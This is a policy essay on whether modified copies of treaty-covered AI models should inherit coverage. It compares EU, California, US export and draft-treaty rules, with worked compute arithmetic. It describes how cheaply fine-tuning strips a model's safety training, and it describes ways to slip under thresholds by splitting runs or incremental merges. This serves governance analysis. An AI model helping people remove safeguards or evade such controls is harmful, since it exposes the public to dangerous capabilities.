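# Should modified copies of a covered AI model be covered too? The argument from cheap removal of safety training

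## What a descendant of a covered model is

A descendant of an AI model is any other model that someone makes by copying or changing the original's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The original is called the ancestor. People make descendants for ordinary reasons, such as fitting a model onto a cheaper computer, training it further on medical notes or a minority language, or combining the strengths of two models. Some people make them to get answers to requests that the original refuses.

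A covered model is an AI model to which a treaty or law attaches duties or limits. If coverage lapses whenever somebody alters a few weights, it is easy to escape, but if it extends to everything made from those weights, it may reach a great many models, some of them harmless. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a descendant of a covered model is covered too, and in particular what to presume about a descendant that nobody has examined.

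### Weights and safety training

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Text enters as numbers, which each layer multiplies and adds according to its weights before passing the results on. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A training program sets the weights by comparing the model's output with the desired output, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this over an enormous number of examples. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of weights in modern models at hundreds of billions to trillions.

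Most of the computing goes into the first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Pre-training produces a model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

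Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, or score its answers and reward the ones they prefer, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly each time. The refusals therefore depend on the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and further training on examples of complying with harmful requests can change those weights again. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which training on a handful of harmful examples made two models comply with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that were not in the examples. The researchers inferred that the extra training had removed guardrails and exposed behaviour the models already had, rather than teaching them new harmful behaviour.

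Making such a change requires access to the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own computers, and users send in text and get text back. This lets the developer filter what passes through and watch for abuse. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and the download need not include the developer's filters. Some developers of closed models let customers train a model further without giving them the weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have undone safety training this way too. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, and the developer can switch it off.

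A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. It adds that sharing a single altered version can put a model with weakened safeguards into many hands. Licences offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models and that the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

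### Ways of making a descendant

Copying duplicates the files and changes nothing in them. The copy behaves exactly as the original does, whatever name its new owner gives it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually far less than the original training. It can add a skill, change the tone or remove refusals. Some fine-tuners leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that works only together with them. The adapter file contains none of the ancestor's weights, so the descendant exists only once someone combines the two.

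Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, such as averaging, without further training. A merged model therefore has more than one parent.

These operations can follow one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and contains 146 descendants. IBM's model has eighteen children, five fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, yet the tree runs to five generations. A rule about descendants therefore has to work for a quantized copy of a fine-tune of a fine-tune, made by someone who may never have dealt with IBM.

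Giving a model better instructions or connecting it to software tools does not create a descendant, because this changes the model's behaviour but not its weights. Distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", does not create a descendant of the teacher either if the student started from its own weights. A treaty meant to cover such students would need a separate clause.

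### What it means to regulate models

An AI treaty could regulate chips, training, finished models, or how people use those models, and the choice matters a good deal for descendants of a covered model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and finds that their number is growing.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative draft aimed at preventing artificial superintelligence, regulates the act of training. Its *Article IV* bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported to an international agency beforehand, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need nothing. *Article II* counts fine-tuning as a training run because it optimises a model's weights. Copying a file is plainly not a training run,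 and on a natural reading neither is averaging two sets of weights. Under these limits, a person could make most kinds of descendant without coming close to a regulated act.

A treaty that regulates models attaches its duties to the finished model. No such treaty is in force, but the European Union's AI Act does this within one jurisdiction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the Act, treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Regulating models this way requires a rule for deciding when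 a modified model is still the same model, when it is a different model that is also covered, and when it is a different model that is not covered.

Three questions are confused here: whether the descendant is covered, what coverage requires or forbids, and which person, company or state must comply. In its guidelines, the Commission separates the first question from the last, with distinct steps for determining whether a model is general-purpose, whether a given company is its provider, and whether an exemption relieves that company of some obligations.

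Suppose a student keeps a copy of a covered model on a university computer. The copy could be covered while the student has no duties, because the treaty requires the original developer to do the testing. Or the only duty on copies could be a ban on passing them on, which would bind the student but require no work. Or a site that hosts models could have to check what it distributes. The copy has the same status in all three cases. Treaties also bind states first. In the draft above, each party agrees to refrain from forbidden training and to prevent it within its jurisdiction, and national law would then have to assign duties to particular people or organizations.

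Many objections to covering descendants concern only the model's status as covered, the duties that follow, or who bears those duties. "A hobbyist cannot run a safety evaluation" is an objection to a duty or to its bearer, while "This model can no longer do anything dangerous" is an objection to status. Modification thresholds in existing rules can also concern different matters. Such a threshold is an amount of added training above which a changed model counts as new, or above which its modifier takes on duties. The EU's threshold concerns the bearer. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This does not by itself settle whether a model modified with less compute is still covered. The *International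 AI Safety Report* calls it unclear who should be held accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

### One ancestor and five descendants

Rules about descendants are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The cases here start from a hypothetical open-weight language model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It has had safety training and refuses harmful requests, but it is capable enough that without those refusals it would be of real use to someone planning a serious attack. A treaty covers this model, and other people then make five models from it.

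| Descendant | How someone makes it | Training added | What differs from the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Duplicates the files | None | Nothing |
| Quantized version | Stores each weight in 4 bits | None | Precision of the weights; size in memory |
| Stripped fine-tune | Trains it on harmful examples for under $200 | Very little | It no longer refuses |
| Merge | Averages its weights with those of an uncovered model | None | Half its parentage |
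| Cut-down model | Removes most of the weights and trains the rest for one task | Some | Most general ability is gone |

An exact copy is the simplest case for deciding whether a descendant is covered, but it still leaves open what duties apply and who bears them, as the student's copy did. The word "model" can mean either a particular file on a particular machine or the set of numbers that the file contains, and an exact copy is a new file with the same numbers.

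Quantizing the model's weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. It also changes the stored numbers, so a regulator who compared the two files digit by digit would conclude that they were different models, even though no one has done any further training. Whoever quantized the model most likely only wanted to run it on smaller hardware.

The stripped fine-tune is the case that worries people. Its price is based on an earlier result cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. The true figure may be higher for a model as large as the imagined ancestor, since Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. At the assumed price, the amount of added training is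 tiny. The draft treaty rates an H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. If such a chip rents for two dollars an hour, $200 buys 100 hours and at most 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than four millionths of the ancestor's training compute and well below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft's reporting duty begins. The modification adds almost no compute, but it changes the model's behaviour in the one respect that the safety training was meant to secure.

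Suppose one parent in the merge is covered, and the other has the same layout of weights but was trained with too little compute to fall under the treaty. A rule of inheritance must then specify whether one covered parent is enough to make the merged model covered, or whether that parent's share of the merge matters, and if so, below what share coverage stops. A rule based on training compute is also hard to apply, because the merging used none, and it is not obvious whether to count the compute of one parent, both, or neither toward the merged model.

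The cut-down model is the opposite case. Suppose it sorts customers' letters by subject and does little else well. Its weights descend from the ancestor's, so if the ancestor's training compute is counted too, the total is still 10^26 FLOP. Judging the model by ability could give a different answer. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. That model exceeds the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but it isn't one if it can competently do only that narrow set of tasks. The Commission's example was narrow from the start, whereas the cut-down model was once general, so someone would have to establish that its general ability is gone and cannot cheaply be restored.

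### Four positions

There are four positions on what status a treaty should give these five models, and others like them, before anyone has examined them individually. Under the first, inheritance by default, every descendant has its ancestor's status unless someone shows, through a set procedure or exit route, that it should not. The second would cover a descendant only if its maker has added a large amount of training, above a modification threshold. The third would hold the original developer responsible for what other people foreseeably make from the weights it released. The fourth rejects inherited status. Regulators would instead judge each model by what it can do, or concentrate on overseeing how people use models, as Stanford HAI recommended.

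## The case for covering every descendant by default

The case for inheritance by default begins with the loophole that opens if changing a few weights ends coverage. The people with most reason to use it are the people the treaty was written for. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The treaty covers the ancestor because of what the ancestor can do.
2. Some cheap changes keep that ability and remove the restraint that safety training added.
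3. If such a change ended coverage, anyone holding the weights could take the model out of the treaty for a trivial sum.
4. Regulators cannot examine every changed copy before it spreads, and they cannot recall a copy that has spread.
5. So every descendant should be covered unless someone shows that it should not be.

The conclusion needs premise 4 because premises 1 to 3 show only that a cheap change must not end coverage. A treaty could satisfy those three premises by keeping lightly changed copies covered and assessing heavily changed ones as new models. Covering every descendant also requires a reason to presume the worst about models nobody has examined.

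### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is about ability, but the laws written so far mostly measure training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export-control rule usually called the AI diffusion rule, treated compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and left room for better measures later. The proxy is tolerable for a model trained from scratch, but it can understate or overstate the ability of a descendant. The stripped fine-tune has all of its ancestor's ability after almost no training of its own, and the cut-down model only sorts letters despite having 10^26 FLOP in its history. An argument based on ability therefore needs some adjustment before it fits a treaty with a compute threshold.

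Premise 2 is the empirical claim that some cheap changes to a model preserve its abilities but remove its restraint, and each effect needs separate evidence. The claim is modest because only some cheap changes need to have both effects. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a similar claim when it cited the ease of removing safeguards as one reason to control the export of weights. The premise does not imply that the modified model is dangerous.

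Premise 3 is true, but covering descendants protects less than it seems to. A terrorist who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove its safety training at home and will not care about its legal status. Status matters to those who obey the law or can be made to: a site that hosts models, a cloud company, a firm selling abroad, or a state that wants its own developers' models left alone. Without that coverage, a site could restrict the original as the treaty requires and offer the stripped copy under another name, and a developer could give its own model a token fine-tune and reissue it as a new, uncovered one. Covering descendants closes these lawful channels, but it does not affect copies on private disks.

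The reason for Premise 4 is that regulators who wrongly cover a harmless model can correct the mistake when its maker applies, but if they wrongly leave out a dangerous model and someone publishes it, they cannot recall the copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned this way about export licences. It judged the harm from even one diversion to be extreme, noted how easily people copy weights, and set a presumption of denial for most destinations.

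The weakness of this argument is that it compares a single mistake of each kind. If harmless descendants vastly outnumber dangerous ones, the many small burdens of covering them could add up to more than the rare large harm of missing a dangerous one. The size of those burdens depends on the duties that come with coverage and on whether ordinary people can afford to rebut the presumption that their model is covered. If nobody can afford to, the presumption works in practice as a flat rule.

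### Ability, or the risk that remains

The argument so far assumes that whether a model is covered depends on what it can do. If coverage depends instead on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, letting modified copies inherit the original's status can give the wrong answer.

Suppose testers score dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the treaty covers models that score 50 or more. The ancestor model scores 80 with its refusals removed, but users can get only 15 out of it with them in place. The difference of 65 is its safety gap. If coverage depends on ability, the ancestor is covered, and a fine-tuned copy without the refusals correctly inherits that status because it also scores 80. If coverage depends on the risk that remains with refusals in place, the ancestor scores 15 and is not covered, and the copy would inherit that status despite scoring 80.

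Let C be a model's score without safeguards, G its safety gap and t the treaty's threshold. A capability-based rule compares C with t, and a risk-based rule compares C − G with t. Removing the safeguards reduces G to zero and leaves C roughly unchanged. The two rules disagree about the ancestor whenever C ≥ t > C − G, meaning that it reaches the threshold without its safeguards but falls below it with them.

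Coverage based on risk is also unstable. A model with no safety training would be covered. If someone trained it to refuse harmful requests, it would no longer be covered, and if someone else removed that training, it would be covered again. Each change would cost perhaps a few hundred dollars.

Defenders of the risk-based approach have two replies. They can give up inheritance and judge each descendant by its own remaining risk, which is coherent but leaves regulators to find the copies whose safeguards have been removed. Or they can discount any safeguard that a stranger could cheaply remove. For open-weight models, that is close to judging by ability. For closed models it is not, because the developer keeps control of the weights and the filters, and it seems fair to give those safeguards some weight.

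In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by ability. The term meant, roughly, a broadly trained and widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards against those uses, so neither the ancestor's refusals nor their removal would have changed a model's status. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the definition has no legal force.

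Under a definition like that one, a fine-tuned copy stripped of its safety training is covered because of its own properties, whatever model it came from. A rule that copies inherit coverage then serves as a rule of evidence, letting regulators presume that the copy still has the ability without testing for it. The rule matters more where coverage depends on training compute, because the copy's own training would fall far below the threshold.

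### Counting the ancestor's compute

If regulators count only the training compute that a modifier adds, the stripped fine-tune totals at most 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Under cumulative counting, which also includes the ancestor's training compute, it totals slightly over 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53, a transparency law enacted in September 2025, counts training compute cumulatively. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". So a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has made a frontier model, though neither step would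 have been enough alone. The hypothetical ancestor took exactly 10^26 operations, so it falls just short of the definition, but on a literal reading the run that strips its safety training would bring the total above the threshold.

The person who removed the safety training would probably still have no duties under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train it. Someone who spent $200 modifying a model has not done this, unless a court counts the original developer's compute as theirs. The law can therefore treat a descendant as a frontier model without giving anyone duties for it. Frontier developers, by contrast, must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Those with annual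 revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

The AI diffusion rule went further and, within its narrow scope, came close to covering descendants by default. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counted both pre-training and any later training towards that figure. For models produced abroad with controlled US chips, a note specified that a controlled model stayed controlled after further training, such as fine-tuning or quantization, even if that work was done on uncontrolled chips.

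Under the rule, if more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the generating model was closed, the operations spent training it. A student model distilled from a closed teacher could therefore become controlled because of the teacher's compute, even though it contained none of the teacher's weights. No operation was counted twice. A treaty could apply the same principle to merges, so that if someone averages two fine-tunes of the same ancestor, the ancestor's 10^26 FLOP would be counted once.

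None of this is now in force. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). A new export rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

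A drawback of cumulative counting is that the total can only rise, so the cut-down model stays above the threshold permanently. Used alone, cumulative counting has the same effect as a rule that descendants inherit coverage and can never lose it.

### When an exemption passes down

The diffusion rule exempted open-weight models and models derived from them, unless the modifier's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a benchmark, whichever was higher. (The explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list entry has 2.5 × 10^25.) The benchmark was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one, using the most efficient published methods. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, simplifies this to the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The fixed figure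 applied when the benchmark was below 10^26, while a benchmark of 2 × 10^26 would have let a modifier add up to 5 × 10^25 operations. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had a comparable threshold of 3 × 10^25, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The fine-tune that removes safety training uses about 1/70,000 of the fixed limit. Both it and its ancestor would have been exempt because the ancestor is open-weight.

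The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for now. It also wanted people to be able to fine-tune open models for useful purposes. Once the originals were exempt, it was consistent to exempt lightly changed copies too. Requiring a licence for a copy without safety training would achieve little when anyone abroad could download the original and remove the training themselves. But this means that if a treaty exempts an open-weight model and modified copies inherit the original's status, copies stripped of their safety training will be exempt as well.

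### Two older rules that follow descent

US hazardous-waste regulations address a similar problem with the "derived-from rule" in Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, waste that comes from treating, storing or disposing of a hazardous waste, such as sludge, ash or leachate, also counts as hazardous. Without such a rule, a company could burn a regulated waste and dump the ash wherever it liked.

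If the original waste was regulated for a measurable property, such as being corrosive, its residues stop being regulated once they no longer have any such property. Residues of waste that the Environmental Protection Agency has listed as hazardous generally stay regulated, even if they test clean, until the agency grants a "delisting" petition. The exception is waste listed only because it is ignitable, corrosive or reactive. The petitioner must use at least four representative samples to show that the waste does not meet the criteria for which the agency listed it, and the agency must consider whether anything else in it is dangerous. A successful petition covers waste from only one facility.

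Under this approach, coverage is inherited by default but can be removed, and the burden of proof falls where the argument for AI models would put it. The comparison fails in some respects. The agency can identify the operator of the incinerator that produces the ash, and the amount of ash is limited, while anyone with a suitable computer can make a descendant of a model and copy it without limit. A few hundred dollars might also restore a harmful property that a model has lost, but would not usually do so for treated waste, so testing the model once, as submitted, is not enough. Software is easier in one respect, because identical weights have the same abilities wherever they are, whereas two piles of ash always differ a little. One decision could therefore cover every exact copy of a model.

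The treaty precedent is the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which lists species in three appendices, with the strictest controls in Appendix I. For animals in Appendices I and II, Article I extends the controls to "any readily recognizable part or derivative thereof", so ivory carvings and crocodile-skin handbags are covered without being listed. For plants in Appendix II, and for all species in Appendix III, the controls cover only the parts and derivatives that the appendices specify. The treaty therefore uses both defaults, depending on the type of organism and the level of protection. A treaty on AI could likewise limit automatic coverage to descendants of its most dangerous models.

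CITES also lets the parties exempt certain products by attaching a note to a listing, as they have for the seeds of many plants. Article VII treats Appendix I animals bred in captivity for commercial purposes as if they were in Appendix II, so they remain covered, but less strictly.

CITES controls have a different purpose, though. They cover carvings because demand for carvings kills elephants, whereas copying a model does not harm the original, and the danger comes from the descendant. Applying the phrase "readily recognizable" to models is a bigger practical problem. A customs officer can often recognise ivory, and a later resolution of the parties also covers goods whose label or packaging indicates that they come from a listed species. Someone who removes a model's safety training can leave the original model's name off the modified copy.

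### An illustrative clause

No published treaty draft appears to adopt the full rule. The draft treaty against superintelligence, for example, regulates training runs instead of finished models. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any treaty or bill.

> A model is covered if anyone made its weights, wholly or partly, by copying, converting, further training or combining the weights of a covered model, directly or through other models. Any person may apply to the Agency to remove a descendant from coverage. The Agency shall remove it if tests show that, with its safeguards disabled, it lacks the capabilities for which its ancestor was covered, and that further training of up to 10^22 FLOP does not restore them. The removal also applies to exact copies of the tested weights, and to models made from them solely by conversion or by further training of up to 10^22 FLOP in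 total. This article determines only whether a model is covered and places no duties on anyone.

Applied to the five descendants, it gives these results:

| Descendant | Status when made | Prospects of an application |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Covered | None, since it has every ability of its ancestor |
| Quantized version | Covered | Poor, unless storing the weights in 4 bits destroyed the dangerous abilities |
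| Stripped fine-tune | Covered | Very poor, since the tests ignore refusals |
| Merge | Covered through one parent | Uncertain; depends on the abilities that testers find |
| Cut-down model | Covered | Good, if brief retraining does not bring the abilities back |

The clause is bluntest with merges, where one covered parent is enough for coverage even if it contributes one percent of the average. Drafters could set a minimum share, but unless regulators added up the shares across successive merges, someone could blend in a little of the covered model at a time until the result was nearly identical to it. Paragraph 3 similarly leaves out merging because someone could split the ancestor's layers into two files, each useless alone, get both removed from coverage and put them back together.

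The retraining budget of 10^22 FLOP matters most for the cut-down model. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, one attempt to restore its abilities would cost testers at least $5,600. A company could afford that for its letter sorter, but many hobbyists could not. Someone who spent ten times as much might still restore abilities that the test did not. A larger retraining budget would catch more of these cases, but it would also make it more expensive for makers of harmless models to have them removed from coverage.

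## The case for covering only large modifications

A modification threshold would spare the makers of harmless models from having to apply to have them removed from coverage. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model on a few thousand recipes would not have to prove anything, because the rules would apply only to people who add a lot of training. The European Union has worked out a fairly detailed rule of this kind, although its threshold determines who has duties, not whether the original model is covered.

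### The European Union's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act's preamble acknowledges that people may fine-tune such models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when doing so makes them a provider. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its July 2025 guidelines by reasoning from ordinary product law, under which a product may count as new after an important overhaul. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

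The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original's training compute as an indicator of such a change. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and for any other general-purpose model it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fixed thresholds can be much stricter. Someone modifying the hypothetical ancestor, which took 10^26 FLOP to train, could use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider if they knew or could estimate that total, but only a tenth as much if they could not.

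The threshold is relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission estimates that training a large language model takes approximately 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. If the original training used D tokens and the modification uses d, the ratio of the modification's computation to the original's is d/D, since 6 × P appears in both. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore exceeds the threshold only if it uses more than a third as much text as the original training did. A fixed limit, such as the one in California's SB 1047, would be easier to reach on a large model than on a small one with the same data.

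The Commission gives several reasons for placing duties on people whose modifications exceed the threshold. Regulators and companies that build on the model need to know how it has changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect that risk.

The new provider's documentation must cover only the modification, and their copyright policy and data summary only the data they added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the heavily modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the related safety duties. They may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but they must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds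 for an exemption.

The one-third figure seems to have stayed in place into 2026. It appears in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and in May 2026 the download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed only the original version. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but probably meant 2025. The Commission's AI Office has since published further answers, which make responsibility depend on both the level of modification and who controls the result, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

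### What happens below the threshold

A model modified with less compute than that may still fall within the Act. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so quantizing the model or lightly retraining it does not end the provider's duties. The Commission says different considerations apply when other people modify the model, but the only question it discusses is when those people become providers.

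The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the original provider remains responsible for small changes made by outsiders, unless perhaps the modifier markets the result under its own name. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) also finds it unclear whether the Act regulates certain modified models at all.

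The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, does not remove the uncertainty. According to Orrick, signatories promise to keep a model's documentation up to date, including for updated versions of the same model, and the Code's form covers information about modified or fine-tuned models. A developer that releases a new version of a model it has already documented can amend the existing record, but the Code does not bind someone else who downloads the weights and has not signed it.

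Under the EU's rule, a modified copy of a model with systemic risk is probably covered whether the modification is small or large. A lightly modified copy is most naturally treated as the original model, which is covered. A heavily modified copy is a new model, which the Commission presumes to be covered. The rule therefore gives weak support to a treaty in which small changes end coverage.

### A draft treaty that regulates training runs

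The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to prevent it. The treaty would require reports on training above 10^22 FLOP, and would ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP and any training run above 10^24 FLOP. These thresholds would apply to people whether or not they claim to be a model's new provider. Under Article II, all training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as further training, so the 10^23 FLOP limit would apply to anyone fine-tuning today's open-weight models.

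A developer who reports a run must hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. Under *Article IV*, the inspecting agency may also ask for the finished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period.

These powers apply to models in training. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles, and none appears to limit possessing or copying existing weights. The first article prohibits deploying superintelligence, which would presumably forbid running a copy of a superintelligent model, but no such model exists yet. Other articles require owners to keep clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors can check how the chips are used. Someone running a model stripped of its safety training on a single chip at home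 would be outside those facilities.

The omission is deliberate, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is meant to preserve the use of existing models, including ones that developers could not lawfully train again. MIRI's researchers estimate that training the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the draft's upper limit, yet people could go on using it. MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and removing refusals from DeepSeek-R1 does not bring superintelligence closer. But the researchers concede that if a model capable of causing a catastrophe already existed, governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. A treaty that covers models because of their dangerous abilities is designed for that situation.

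### What a compute threshold can detect

Researchers have removed a model's refusals in about half an hour on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most AI models. An H100 GPU has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so it can perform at most about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in half an hour. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, its training took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

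| Amount of training | FLOP | Compared with the half-hour run | Time on the same GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour run | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| MIRI draft's reporting line | 10^22 | About 5,600 times | About 116 days |
| EU's lowest fallback figure | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 18,500 times | Just over a year |
| MIRI draft's ban on further training | 10^23 | About 56,000 times | About 3 years |
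| One third of Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 1.2 million times | About 67 years |

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. For a model with 70 billion weights, 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP is enough to train on about 4.3 million tokens, roughly the text of a few dozen novels. Training on the same number of tokens of case law or recipes takes the same compute, because the formula accounts for the amount of text but not its content. A threshold low enough to cover the half-hour run would therefore also cover much ordinary fine-tuning of large models. Quantization and merging involve no added training, so no threshold above zero would cover them.

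A compute threshold is much better at detecting long further training meant to make a model substantially more capable. Adding 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to Llama 3 70B would take a thousand H100s more than three weeks, even at top speed. Training on that scale leaves invoices, electricity bills and probably a cloud company's records. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach its threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since developers may later use much more compute to modify models.

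Even for large runs, the threshold has weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures. Developers could also stay under the threshold by splitting the training. Orrick notes that the EU guidelines leave open whether a modifier's successive changes are counted together, and the limits in *Article IV* apply to each run. If four companies in turn each added 30 percent of the original model's training compute, the added training would exceed the original training, though no company would have crossed the one-third threshold.

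A fixed compute limit also becomes less strict in practice as training methods improve. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 10^23 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP now. For this reason, the draft lets its technical body revise the limits and would restrict research into more efficient training.

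### The defenders' reply

Defenders of thresholds can accept this arithmetic and answer that the threshold is meant to leave ordinary users alone and was never meant to catch people who remove refusals. The European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. The FAQ treats the one-third figure as the test itself, although the guidelines use it as an indicator of significant change.

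Defenders can also argue that the original provider is better placed to deal with small changes. The Commission gives duties to large modifiers because the original provider cannot foresee what so much training will do. But the provider should be able to foresee small changes, and few are easier to foresee than the removal of refusals. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can remove the refusals itself and test the modified model. If it has done this properly, making every later hobbyist repeat the assessment would add paperwork but very little new information.

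This seems right about who should do the testing, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave small changes out of coverage. A developer may foresee that strangers will remove its model's safety training and still have no way to stop them once the weights are public. The developer may also have closed down or be in a country that has not joined the treaty. Sites that host models still need to know whether a stripped copy is covered, however good the original developer's tests were.

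### A trigger based on effect

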